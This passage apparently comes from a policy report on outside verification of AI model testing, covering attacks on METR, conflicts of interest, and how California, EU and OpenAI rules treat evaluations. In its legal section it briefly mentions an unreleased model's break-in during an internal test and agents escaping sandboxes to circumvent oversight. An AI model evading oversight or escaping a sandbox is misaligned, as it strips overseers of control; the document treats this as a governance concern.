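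Every outside group with access is another possible target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both cases as near misses and increased its spending on security. Verifiers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and giving up their access afterwards, though this gives the developer more control over what they see.

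That control can create a conflict of interest. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying that it took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. This removes one reason to be lenient, but a group that needs a developer's permission for its next visit may still hesitate to offend it. There is no sign that METR softened its findings, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. Still, a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw would make outside verification more credible.

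Given these constraints, it makes sense for the contractor to run the routine checks, the developer to confirm them, and outsiders to test a sample of environments without notice. A full independent investigation is worth its cost and risk mainly after serious incidents.

### What is binding

Much of this depends on company policy or agreements between companies. Anthropic has asked its partners to commit to its practices for outside testers, and it plans to keep revising those practices.

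The law does affect the risk assessments that use the test results. Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice on general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the same two laws. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal deployment, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. The July break-in involved an unreleased model in an internal test, so it is at the edge of that scope. Agents that escape a sandbox could reasonably count as circumventing oversight, but a broken grader or an unsolvable task would be harder to include.

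In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States that depend on what models can do. If a developer's legal duties begin when a model crosses a capability threshold, a missing tool or an unsolvable task in the test environment could keep the model's measured score below the threshold and so exempt the developer. Such a law would therefore need to specify what evidence makes a low score acceptable.

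Politicians have also asked for information directly, with limited success. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked about the company's rules for escalating incidents to its leadership and reporting them to the government and affected parties. The office also complained that Anthropic had not said in its first reply whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee such incidents don't happen again.
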